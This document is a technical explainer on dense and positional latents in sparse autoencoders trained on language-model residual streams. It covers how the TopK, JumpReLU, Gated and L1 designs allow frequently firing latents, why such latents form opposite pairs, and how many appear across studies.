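# Dense and Positional Latents in Residual Stream Dictionaries

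## Sparse dictionaries, the residual stream and dense latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers train to take apart the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector inside the model as a sum of a few units, called latents, chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognisable and stays at zero when that thing is absent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a well-known example from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent that fires strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on similar landmarks.

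Trained dictionaries also regularly contain dense latents, which fire on a tenth to a half of all tokens (words or pieces of words). In the fullest study of them, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found some that track how far the text, paragraph or sentence has run, and others that track word class or the model's uncertainty about the next token. More than half remained unexplained. A dense latent may be a defect of the training procedure, or it may pick up something that really is present in the language model most of the time.

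### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and carry one vector per token from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The embedding is a learned vector that depends only on which token it is. In transformers of the older type, such as GPT-2, a second learned vector for the token's place in the text joins it before the first layer, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. It does so in two steps: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron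 (MLP), which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as one long sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. A residual vector from the middle of a model therefore combines the token's identity, its position and the results of every earlier layer in a few hundred or few thousand numbers. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times as many neurons in the preceding layers as there are dimensions to carry their results.

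The MLP's activations are a different sort of object. An MLP layer computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ spreads the stream vector out over the layer's neurons, $\sigma$ acts on each neuron by itself, and $W_2$ maps the outcome back to the width of the stream. "MLP activations" means the neuron values just after $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, then every activation is zero or positive, and zero has a natural reading: this neuron is off. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained their dictionaries on this kind of activation, from a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

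A residual stream coordinate can take either sign, and zero doesn't mean that anything is absent. The coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what activates a given neuron, even if the answer is often a jumble. Asking what a single residual coordinate represents makes little sense, and anyone who wants to interpret the stream has to find the meaningful directions first. The residual stream also carries information forward from earlier layers. A position signal that enters at the bottom can appear in every residual vector above, while one layer's MLP activations reflect it only as far as that layer's neurons respond to it.

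Researchers work on the residual stream anyway, for practical reasons among others. Templeton and colleagues chose it because it is smaller than the MLP layer, which makes dictionaries cheaper to train. They also expected it to help with features that the model spreads over several layers. (A feature, here, is a property that the language model itself represents; a latent may or may not match one.)

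### How a dictionary rebuilds a vector

Sun and colleagues write the dictionary as two equations. For an activation vector $x$,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per latent and is much longer than $x$. Each latent has an encoder direction, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. To compute a latent's entry, the dictionary takes the dot product of $x$ with the encoder direction, adds a bias and applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$, which returns zero unless the result is large enough. If the entry is nonzero, the latent fires, and the dictionary adds its decoder direction, scaled by that entry, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The last term, $b_{\text{dec}}$, is added to every reconstruction. It can represent anything that is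 identical on all tokens, so a constant offset doesn't require a latent, and a dense latent is only useful if it represents something that varies between tokens.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$, while keeping $f(x)$ sparse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. L0 was below 300 in the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Four designs are common in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they keep L0 low.

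The oldest uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, which penalises each latent in proportion to how strongly it fires. (Training must also control the length of the decoder directions, or it could reduce the penalty by making activations small and decoder vectors long.) L1 stands in for L0, which is a plain count and so gives no gradient for training. But the L1 penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a single latent that should take the value 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the dictionary reconstructs only half of the input even though it could reconstruct it perfectly.

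The Gated SAE splits the encoder into two paths. One path determines whether a latent fires and the other determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For each token, their encoder scores every latent, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ chosen by the researcher.

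A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. The Gemma Scope dictionaries, which supply much of the evidence on dense latents, are JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Their training penalised L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no usable one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes.

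All four designs limit how many latents fire on a token, either exactly or on average, but none limits how often a given latent fires across tokens.

### Why sparsity, and what strains it

The case for sparsity starts from a limit on orthogonal directions. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ of them, but language models appear to represent far more than $d$ features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model does this by giving features directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. The interference is rare if most features are off most of the time, and a nonlinearity can then filter out much of it, but it overwhelms the signal when many features are on at once.

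Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a network small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. In the synthetic training data, each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When the features were always on, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network began to store more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles.

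Sparsity also makes possible the reverse step, in which a dictionary infers a long list of latent activations from a much shorter vector. In general, infinitely many lists would fit the vector. Bricken and colleagues note that the problem becomes solvable only if one looks for a list that is mostly zeros, which is the classic problem of compressed sensing. Their other reason for seeking sparsity was more of a hunch, based on the fact that the features researchers already knew about in language models seemed to be highly sparse.

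Superposition doesn't require every feature to be sparse. In the toy network, three of the five always-on features were lost, but the two most important got clean directions of their own. A large model could presumably also give clean directions to a few quantities that matter everywhere. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. If it is right, it explains how a model can store many rare features, but it doesn't rule out a few common ones alongside them.

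The sparsity assumption is that a feature is an event that occurs or doesn't, which poorly describes a quantity that has a value at every token. A latent for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge can stay at zero on almost every token, but the number of tokens since the last full stop is always defined and always useful. Sun and colleagues observe that a model must track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop, and suggest that it might therefore keep this information in a consistent direction in every residual vector. A dictionary trained to reconstruct those vectors would then have to reconstruct that component too. It could divide the count into short ranges and assign a latent to each (tokens 1 to 3, tokens 4 to 6 and so on), but some latent would still have to be active at every token. Or it could use a latent that is active much of the time.

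### Density, and why it isn't position

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens in a given corpus on which it fires. In a corpus of 1,000 tokens, a latent that fires on 4 has density 0.004, and one that fires on 240 has density 0.24. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if its density is above 0.1, so the second is dense. The threshold is a convention, but latents above it are outliers. For example, if a dictionary has 16,384 latents and 100 of them fire on an average token, the mean density is about 0.006, and a latent at the threshold fires about sixteen times as often as the average latent.

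A position latent is one whose activation depends on the token's place in the text, paragraph or sentence, however often it fires. Suppose a position latent fires only at positions 40 to 45 of every text. In texts of 1,024 tokens, the length that Sun and colleagues used to look for position latents, its density is 6/1,024, or about 0.006, which is ordinary. In texts of 64 tokens, the length that Gao and colleagues used in all their experiments, its density is 6/64, or about 0.094, and firing at one more position would make it count as dense. Density thus depends partly on the corpus and how it is divided into texts, so a density figure from one study doesn't automatically apply to another.

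A latent can also be dense without being positional. One that fires on most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs is dense because these words are common, but its activation may not depend on where they appear in the sentence.

### Three questions in one

"Artifact or real?" sounds like one question about dense latents. It contains three, and a latent can pass on one and fail on another.

One question is whether the dense signal is present in the activations. A latent could fire on a third of all tokens because the residual vectors vary along some direction across that many tokens. It could also fire that often because training left it in a poor state, or because it combines many unrelated rare features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of such features, and they consider telling these apart from true dense features an open problem.

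Another question is whether the model uses the signal. A residual vector might still carry a trace of position from the embedding that no later layer uses. Someone with access to the activations could then recover the position accurately, even though removing it would not change the model's predictions. Testing this requires changing the signal and checking whether the output changes.

The remaining question, whether each latent matches one thing the model represents, is the hardest, and density makes it harder. Suppose the model stores two quantities along directions $u$ and $v$, and a dictionary can describe the plane they span either with latents along $u$ and $v$ or with latents along two slanted directions between them. If the quantities are rare and rarely occur together, the slanted pair needs two active latents where the true pair needs one, so the pressure for sparsity favours the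 true pair. If both quantities are present on nearly every token, either pair needs two active latents, and sparsity no longer favours the true one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that dense latents may span the right space without lining up with the model's own dense features. The problem isn't limited to dense latents. Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, although the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable.

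Each kind of evidence on dense latents answers at most some of these questions. Counting dense latents shows how common they are but answers none of the three. Researchers can also delete the directions that dense latents span and train a new dictionary on what is left. If few new dense latents appear, that is evidence about what the activations contain, but not about whether the model uses it. A correlation between a latent and sentence position is also evidence about the activations. It gives only a hint about what the latent matches, because a slanted latent would correlate with position too. Interventions can test whether the model uses a signal, but they have a similar limitation, because pushing the model along a slanted direction will also change its output. A training penalty that removes dense latents shows that a dictionary can work without them, but the signal may still be there,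 divided among latents that fire less often.

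## Why sparse training allows dense latents, and why they come in opposite pairs

A short calculation shows why a limit on how many latents fire on each token doesn't limit the density of any single latent. Picture a table with a row for each of $N$ tokens and a column for each of $M$ latents, with a 1 wherever a latent fires and a 0 everywhere else. L0 is the number of ones divided by $N$. Counting the ones column by column gives the same total as counting them row by row, so

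$$\text{L0} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$, the share of ones in its column. L0 is the sum of all the densities, or $M$ times their mean. A penalty on L0 therefore acts on the mean density, and the spread around that mean makes no difference to it.

In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the mean density is about 0.00305. If ten of the latents have density 0.5, they account for 5 of the 50 firings on an average token. The other 16,374 latents account for the remaining 45, which lowers their mean density to about 0.00275. The penalty is the same as it would be if all 16,384 latents fired equally often.

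Splitting a latent with density 0.5 into ten that fire on separate tokens, each with density 0.05, doesn't reduce the penalty either. It helps only if the ten decoder directions fit the activations better than the one did, and they can't if the signal lies along a single straight line. Splitting is also harder in ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries because their latents fire whenever a score is high enough. A latent that measures a quantity along one line can fire on all values above 2, but not on just the values between 2 and 3. Such a dictionary can give each short range its own latent only if the language model stores the ranges in different directions.

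Whether a latent should fire on a given token depends on how much error it removes there. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows this by deriving the usual encoders from a standard method for finding sparse reconstructions. If error is half the squared distance, leaving out a component of size $u$ adds $u^2/2$ to the error, while including it adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$, so a latent should fire when its score exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the threshold is 1. A component of size 3 then adds 4.5 to the error if the dictionary leaves it out and 0.5 to the penalty if it doesn't, whether the component is present on one token in a thousand or one in two. TopK dictionaries have no $\lambda$, but a dense latent similarly stays among the $k$ largest scores by beating the next candidate on each token where it fires.

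This explains how a dense latent can survive training, but not why one forms. A dense latent forms only if the activations vary along some direction on a large share of tokens, or if one latent reduces the error by standing in for many rarer features. We can't distinguish these two cases from the L0 calculation.

### What changes under the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty depends on how strongly latents fire as well as how often. If $m_i$ is the mean activation of latent $i$ on the tokens where it fires, the average penalty per token is

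$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, m_i$$

Under an L1 penalty, a latent with density 0.5 and a mean activation of 3 when active contributes $1.5\lambda$, while one with the same density and a mean activation of 0.1 contributes $0.05\lambda$. Under L0, both contribute $0.5\lambda$.

Large components suffer most from this. With half the squared distance as the error, the best response to a component of size $u$ under L1 is to activate the latent at $u - \lambda$, which is the shrinkage that Gated SAEs aim to avoid. Penalty and remaining error then add up to $\lambda u - \lambda^2/2$. For $\lambda = 1/2$ this comes to 0.475 when $u = 1.2$ and to 1.375 when $u = 3$, whereas under L0 the cost is 0.5 in both cases. (Researchers would tune $\lambda$ separately for the two penalties, so what matters is that one cost grows with size and the other doesn't.)

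L1 therefore discourages latents that fire both often and strongly, but like L0, it does not specifically penalise density. A latent that fires weakly on half of all tokens adds less to the L1 penalty than one that fires twenty times as strongly on a twentieth of them. Penalising density itself requires a loss term that grows faster than linearly with density, and researchers have since added one.

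### Two latents for one signed quantity

None of the four designs allows a negative activation, so a latent with decoder direction $u$ can move the reconstruction along $u$ but not along $-u$. This is awkward in the residual stream, where a quantity can lie on either side of its average and the sign may matter as much as the size. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a standard dictionary has to represent such a quantity with two latents with opposite decoder directions, one active on each side of the average.

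Suppose the residual vector contains a quantity $z$ along $u$, and $z$ is uniform between −3 and 3. The dictionary can use two latents,

$$f_+ = \max(z, 0), \qquad f_- = \max(-z, 0), \qquad z = f_+ - f_-$$

The first latent's encoder and decoder directions both point along $u$, and the second's both point along $-u$. Each latent fires on half the tokens, they never fire together, and their mean total activation is the mean of $|z|$, which is 1.5.

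The dictionary could also represent $z$ with one latent, by including a constant $-3u$ in the decoder bias and setting $f = z + 3$, which is never negative. This reconstructs $z$ just as well, but the latent fires on every token and has a mean activation of 3. The L1 penalty for the single latent is twice that for the pair. The L0 penalty is the same because both solutions have one active latent per token.

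Thresholds can break the tie, but for a uniform quantity, an L0 penalty still gives no reason to prefer the pair. With a threshold at 1, the pair is inactive whenever $z$ lies between −1 and 1, which is a third of all tokens. The dictionary reconstructs $z$ as 0 there, with a small error, and the pair's share of L0 drops from 1 to 2/3. The single latent with its offset at −3 is inactive only for $z$ below −2, a sixth of all tokens. But if training moves the offset to −2, the single latent is inactive from −3 to −1, which is also a third of all tokens, and its average error is the same as the pair's.

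Sparse training favors an opposite pair over a single latent when the quantity clusters around its average. The pair is inactive in the middle of the range, where most tokens are. A single latent must be inactive at one end, because the dictionary reconstructs every value below the offset as the offset itself. If $z$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1.5, the pair is inactive on about half of all tokens. The best single latent (for $\lambda = 1/2$) is inactive on only about a third, and it leaves a larger error. In a TopK dictionary, an always-active latent would occupy one of the $k$ places on every token, whereas a pair frees that place when $z$ is small and another latent would contribute more.

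The densities of two latents that never fire together add up to at most 1, so if the two are equally dense, neither can exceed 0.5. A threshold lowers both densities further, to 1/3 each in the uniform example. In real dictionaries, opposite pairs should also be more common among dense latents than among sparse ones. A quantity that has a value at every token is likely to vary in both directions, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite for a second latent to represent.

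Zhu and colleagues suggest allowing negative activations instead. Their AbsTopK dictionary keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. On the four small language models they tested, AbsTopK mostly reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries at the same sparsity. Signed activations would remove the need for opposite pairs, but the latents replacing them would still be dense. A signed latent for $z$ would fire wherever either member of the pair fired before, which is two thirds of tokens in the example with a threshold.

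### Pairs in trained dictionaries

Sun and colleagues looked for such pairs in the weights of trained dictionaries. They define an antipodality score for each latent $i$,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cdot \cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

where $e$ and $d$ stand for encoder and decoder directions. The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a latent's best partner has an encoder cosine of −0.96 and a decoder cosine of −0.97, the score is about 0.93. A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to be larger than 0.9 in size, and chance alone won't produce that. In a space with two thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in size, and even the best match among 16,384 of them would stay near 0.1.

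Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1 under this formula, because the product of two positive cosines is positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this by finding the most similar or most opposite partner of every latent. Scores approached 1 only where both cosines were close to −1, so the high scores come from opposite pairs.

The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents, particularly those with density above 0.3, scored above 0.9. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in three other dictionaries: a Gemma Scope JumpReLU dictionary for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, and two TopK dictionaries they trained themselves, on layer 25 of the same model and layer 11 of GPT-2. None of these designs uses an L1 penalty, which favors small activations, so that penalty can't explain the pairs. Prohibiting negative activations and limiting how many latents fire seems to be enough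 to produce them.

In the workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) found that dense latents typically emerge as nearly opposite pairs that together reconstruct particular directions of the residual stream. In an earlier workshop paper from the same year, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents never fire on the same token as their partner, which can't be determined from the weights alone. This is expected if the two latents divide a single signed quantity $z$ between them, since $z$ can't be positive and negative at once.

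If most dense latents in a dictionary have an opposite partner, a hundred of them may describe little more than fifty directions. Pairing also makes one artifact explanation less likely, because a latent that fires constantly just because training left it in a poor state has no obvious reason to have a near-perfect opposite. But any direction along which activations vary on both sides of an average would produce a pair, even if later layers ignore that direction. The pairs are therefore evidence about the shape of the activations, but they don't show whether the model uses these directions.

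The argument also depends on what the dictionary has to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports no opposite pairs among the dense latents of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which predicts MLP outputs across layers rather than reconstructing a single activation vector.

### Are they just the directions of largest variance?

A simpler possibility is that dense latents only reconstruct the top few principal components of the activations, in which case any meaning they have would come from the activations' statistics. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Reconstruction loss is a squared distance, so a dictionary reduces it most by capturing the top components.

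But a feature with high variance isn't necessarily dense. A feature that takes the value 30 on one token in a hundred and is zero otherwise has a variance of about 8.9. The quantity $z$, uniform between −3 and 3 and present on every token, has a variance of 3. PCA would rank the rare feature first, while a sparse dictionary could represent it with a latent of density 0.01.

Sun and colleagues compared the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B with the principal components of its residual stream. One opposite pair consistently reconstructed most of the first component, with a cosine above 0.75. The other dense latents had little of their length along that component, or even within the space of the top five. The pair also appeared in layer 12 dictionaries with other L0 values and sizes, where few other latents aligned with the first component. The pair's two latents are hard to interpret and fit none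 of the study's other types.

A cosine of 0.75 is a fairly loose match, because its square is about 0.56, which leaves 44% of the latent's squared length in other directions. Still, the result goes against the strong form of the variance idea. It also qualifies the earlier workshop paper, in which Stolfo and colleagues described dense latents in general as aligning with principal directions of variance.

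In the newer paper *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside a small linear channel. The channel compresses each residual vector to 24 numbers and expands it again, with no sparsity requirement, and the dictionary reconstructs the rest. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The channel had absorbed the top principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, and a few unusually large coordinates.

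The two findings are compatible if much of the dense signal lies in high-variance directions beyond the first five. The newer finding is also somewhat circular, because a channel exempt from the sparsity constraint will naturally absorb signals that latents firing on many tokens would otherwise carry. Removing the absorbed part raised the language model's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by a factor of 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components raised it by a factor of only 2.8, although Deng and colleagues describe the two sets of directions as geometrically almost identical. Variance therefore mostly explains where the dense signal lies but not how much the model depends on it, and a small difference in direction evidently has a large effect on the model's predictions.

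Sun and colleagues also compared every decoder direction with the decoder bias at each layer and found a group of dense latents with high absolute cosine similarity to the bias. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes this similarity as unique to dense latents. One possible reason is that residual vectors vary in how far they extend in the direction of their mean. The bias would supply the average amount, and a pair of opposite dense latents would adjust it up or down. A single latent with an offset would produce a similar alignment, because its decoder direction has to be opposite to the offset. In both cases, the alignment would reflect how the dictionary divides the reconstruction between its bias and its latents, and would be little evidence of whether the model uses the direction.

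### The right subspace with the wrong axes

Pairing concerns a single line. With several dense quantities at once, a dictionary also has to find the right lines, and slanted latents can reconstruct the activations just as well. Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions of a group of latents and $f$ their activations. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$D f = (D A^{-1})(A f)$$

so the directions $DA^{-1}$ with activations $Af$ give exactly the same reconstruction as the original ones. Each new activation is a mixture of the old ones.

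Mixing features adds proportionally fewer firings as the features become more common. If two independent features are each present on a share $p$ of tokens, latents along the true directions fire a total of $2p$ times per token on average, ignoring signs and thresholds for now. If both latents are mixtures, each fires whenever either feature is present, so the total is $2\,(2p - p^2)$, which is $2 - p$ times as many. This ratio is almost 2 for features present on 1% of tokens, 1.5 at $p = 0.5$, and 1 at $p = 1$.

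The relevant $p$ is how often the underlying quantity is present, which can be much higher than the density of a latent. For example, a latent that fires on a third of all tokens may be half of a pair for a quantity that has a value on every token. If it instead represents a property that is absent from the other two thirds, it is less likely to be mixed with another latent, because mixing would add firings.

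With signed quantities, the sparsity penalty can even favor the wrong directions. Suppose two independent quantities like $z$, both uniform between −3 and 3, lie along perpendicular directions, and each has a pair of latents with a threshold at 1. Together the two pairs use about 1.33 firings per token. If both axes are turned by 45 degrees, each pair reads a mixture of the two quantities. These mixtures cluster more closely around zero than the original quantities, so the turned pairs fire less often, and the total falls to about 1.17. The error rises slightly, but at $\lambda = 1/2$ the turned axes still have a lower total loss. They also have a lower L1 penalty, with a mean total activation of 2.83 against 3. If the two quantities follow bell curves of equal width, all rotations give the same loss. The true axes give the lowest loss only when the quantities are more sharply peaked than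 a bell curve, spending most of their time near the average and occasionally moving far from it. Sparse features fit that description very well, but there is no reason to assume that something like sentence position does.

A more general theory raises the same worry. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) look for conditions under which two training runs with unlimited data would learn nearly the same latents. They assume, among other things, that no two latents always occur together and that two tokens can be drawn with no active latent in common. A single latent that fires on every token violates the second assumption.

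Another condition requires a list of activations to have about the same length as the vector it produces, for any combination of the latents that fire on two given tokens. An exactly opposite pair violates this condition if one latent fires on the first token and the other fires on the second, because giving both equal nonzero activations produces the zero vector. Nelson and colleagues remove opposite latents by using AbsTopK's signed activations. But a signed latent for a quantity that is always present fires on nearly every token, so it comes close to violating the first condition instead.

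These conditions are sufficient, so a dictionary that fails them might still find the right axes, but there is some evidence that dictionaries often don't find them. In *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, dictionaries trained from different random starting points recovered much the same dense subspace but represented it with different latents.

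## How many dense latents there are, by dictionary type, model and layer

Dense latents don't stand out in the first large set of dictionaries, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the MLP activations of one-layer models. To monitor training, they plotted histograms of latent density on a logarithmic scale, many of which had two humps. In their example, the humps are near densities of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, possibly with a further peak near $10^{-3}$. They called the right-hand hump the "high density cluster" but warned that its densities are still very low. Even at $10^{-3}$, a latent fires on one token in a thousand, which is a hundredth of Sun and colleagues' threshold for a dense latent.

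Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost all latents in the high density cluster and almost none in the ultralow density cluster, which they thought was a product of dictionary training and not a real property of the transformer. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model and commented on it alongside the paper, was less sure. More than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and almost all of these had the same encoder direction, so 95% of them fired together on one input. He couldn't interpret the direction, but it appeared again with different random seeds, which suggested to him that it reflected something true about the model.

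The one-layer dictionaries may have had some dense latents. Bricken and colleagues give a typical density range of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, which doesn't exclude outliers, and they don't count the latents with densities above 0.01 or 0.1. They also mention runs with an L0 in the hundreds. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the size they studied most closely, an L0 of 200 would mean an average density of about 0.05. When they tested automated explanations of latents, an average of 12% of a latent's activations on random examples were nonzero, which is hard to reconcile with densities of $10^{-3}$ and below unless the random examples somehow favoured tokens on which the latent fires.

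### From one layer to deep residual streams

When Templeton and colleagues moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which has many layers, they kept the L1 penalty but trained on the residual stream instead of MLP activations. Other groups then replaced the L1 penalty as well. The dictionaries in which Sun and colleagues found their dense latents therefore differ from those trained on the one-layer model in site, model depth and training objective, so we can't tell by comparing them which change led to the dense latents.

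All three are plausible causes. Residual vectors can carry signed quantities, a deep model has more layers in which to compute quantities that matter at every token, and without an L1 penalty, training does not penalize strong activations. Separating these explanations would require training the same type of dictionary on the MLP activations and the residual stream of one model, then repeating this for models of different depths.

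Evidence from a small model suggests that dictionaries trained outside the residual stream can also have many frequent latents. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* released dictionaries for the MLPs of the six-layer model Pythia-70m. One had 8,192 latents and an L0 that its makers considered too high. About a quarter of its latents (2,041) fired on more than 3.8% of tokens. Together they must have contributed at least 78 firings per token, and removing them brought L0 down to just below 40. It's possible that few of these latents were dense by the 0.1 standard, but they were far more frequent than anything Bricken and colleagues describe as typical.

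### Comparing dictionary designs

Researchers at Anthropic looked more directly at the training objective in June 2024, when they compared TopK and Gated dictionaries with standard ones trained under an L1 penalty. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Their counts of frequent latents were:

| Dictionary | L0 | Latents with density above 0.01 | Latents with density above 0.001 |
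|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK, $k=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The researchers wrote that both new designs have more dense latents than the standard one. For the Gated dictionary, that is true only at the lower threshold. It has 8 latents above 0.01, while the standard dictionary has 13. Both thresholds are well below 0.1, so the table doesn't show how many latents were dense in Sun and colleagues' sense.

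L0 is the sum of all the densities, and it differs across the four dictionaries. Part of the $k=50$ dictionary's lead must come from its higher L0. But L0 can't explain why the $k=20$ dictionary has four times as many latents above 0.01 as the standard one, since the $k=20$ dictionary's L0 is only about half as large. It also can't explain the gap between the Gated and standard dictionaries at the lower threshold, because their L0s are almost equal. However, the dictionaries also differed in other aspects of training, such as initialisation, which can affect how many dense latents form. The TopK and Gated dictionaries started with matching encoder and decoder weights.

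The table implies that the standard dictionary relied heavily on very rare latents. Even if its 13 most frequent latents fired on every token and the other 347 above the lower threshold all had density 0.01, together they would supply only about 16.5 of the 38 firings on an average token. At least 21.5 would still have to come from latents with density 0.001 or less, which would take more than 21,000 of them. The Gated dictionary had thousands of latents with densities between 0.001 and 0.01 but very few above that range, possibly because of the L1 penalty on its gating path.

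In TopK dictionaries, raising $k$ from 20 to 50 multiplied L0 by 2.5, the number of latents with a firing frequency above 0.001 by 2.8, and the number above 0.01 by 4.8. A larger $k$ evidently does more than increase every latent's firing frequency by the same factor.

### Are the dense latents a sign of too little sparsity?

The Anthropic researchers also looked at what the densest latents responded to. They were most interested in dictionaries with very many latents and a low L0, so they examined a $k=20$ dictionary with about 256,000 latents, trained on an 18-layer model. Its high-density latents didn't seem pathological to them. At $k=100$, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. The researchers wrote that this would be worrying, but given the better results at low $k$, they mostly took it as a reason to aim for greater sparsity.

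They also described dense latents as a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage, and as pathological at high L0. This made them reconsider the tanh penalty, which levels off as activations grow. Anthropic had once tried it in place of the L1 penalty, but gave up on it because the latents were harder to interpret. It had also produced dense latents, and the researchers now thought it might not have been as bad as it had seemed, at least for large and very sparse dictionaries.

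However, a latent can represent something real in the model and still be hard to interpret. A person who reads the passages on which a latent fires can easily recognise mentions of a bridge, but might not recognise the model's uncertainty about the next word. Lowering $k$ can also hide a dense signal without removing it from the activations. At $k=20$, a latent fires only if its score is among the 20 highest, so a dense signal of moderate size will often end up in the reconstruction error, where nobody inspects it.

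Following the advice to aim for greater sparsity can also make a dictionary worse. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that when L0 is too low, the dictionary mixes correlated features because this improves its reconstruction. Too high an L0 leads to degenerate solutions that also mix features, so the paper agrees with Anthropic that a high L0 can do damage. But it also concludes that most commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low, so researchers who lower $k$ until the dense latents disappear may be making their other latents worse. The right L0 depends on the activations, so we can't tell from the number alone whether $k=100$ was too high for Anthropic's model.

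### How large a share of the dictionary?

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used the 0.1 threshold in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). They trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each on three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and measured densities on 10,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They plotted the share of frequent latents against fidelity, meaning how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real residual vector. This lets readers compare the designs at equal fidelity.

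JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries consistently had more latents with a frequency above 0.1 than Gated ones did, although the share dropped close to zero for the sparsest, least faithful dictionaries. JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. At a threshold of 0.01, Gated dictionaries had about as many latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more among the less sparse dictionaries. This fits the Anthropic table, where the Gated dictionary also has many moderately frequent latents but few very frequent ones. Like the Anthropic researchers, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the densest latents tend to be less interpretable, and that they become more interpretable as the dictionary gets sparser.

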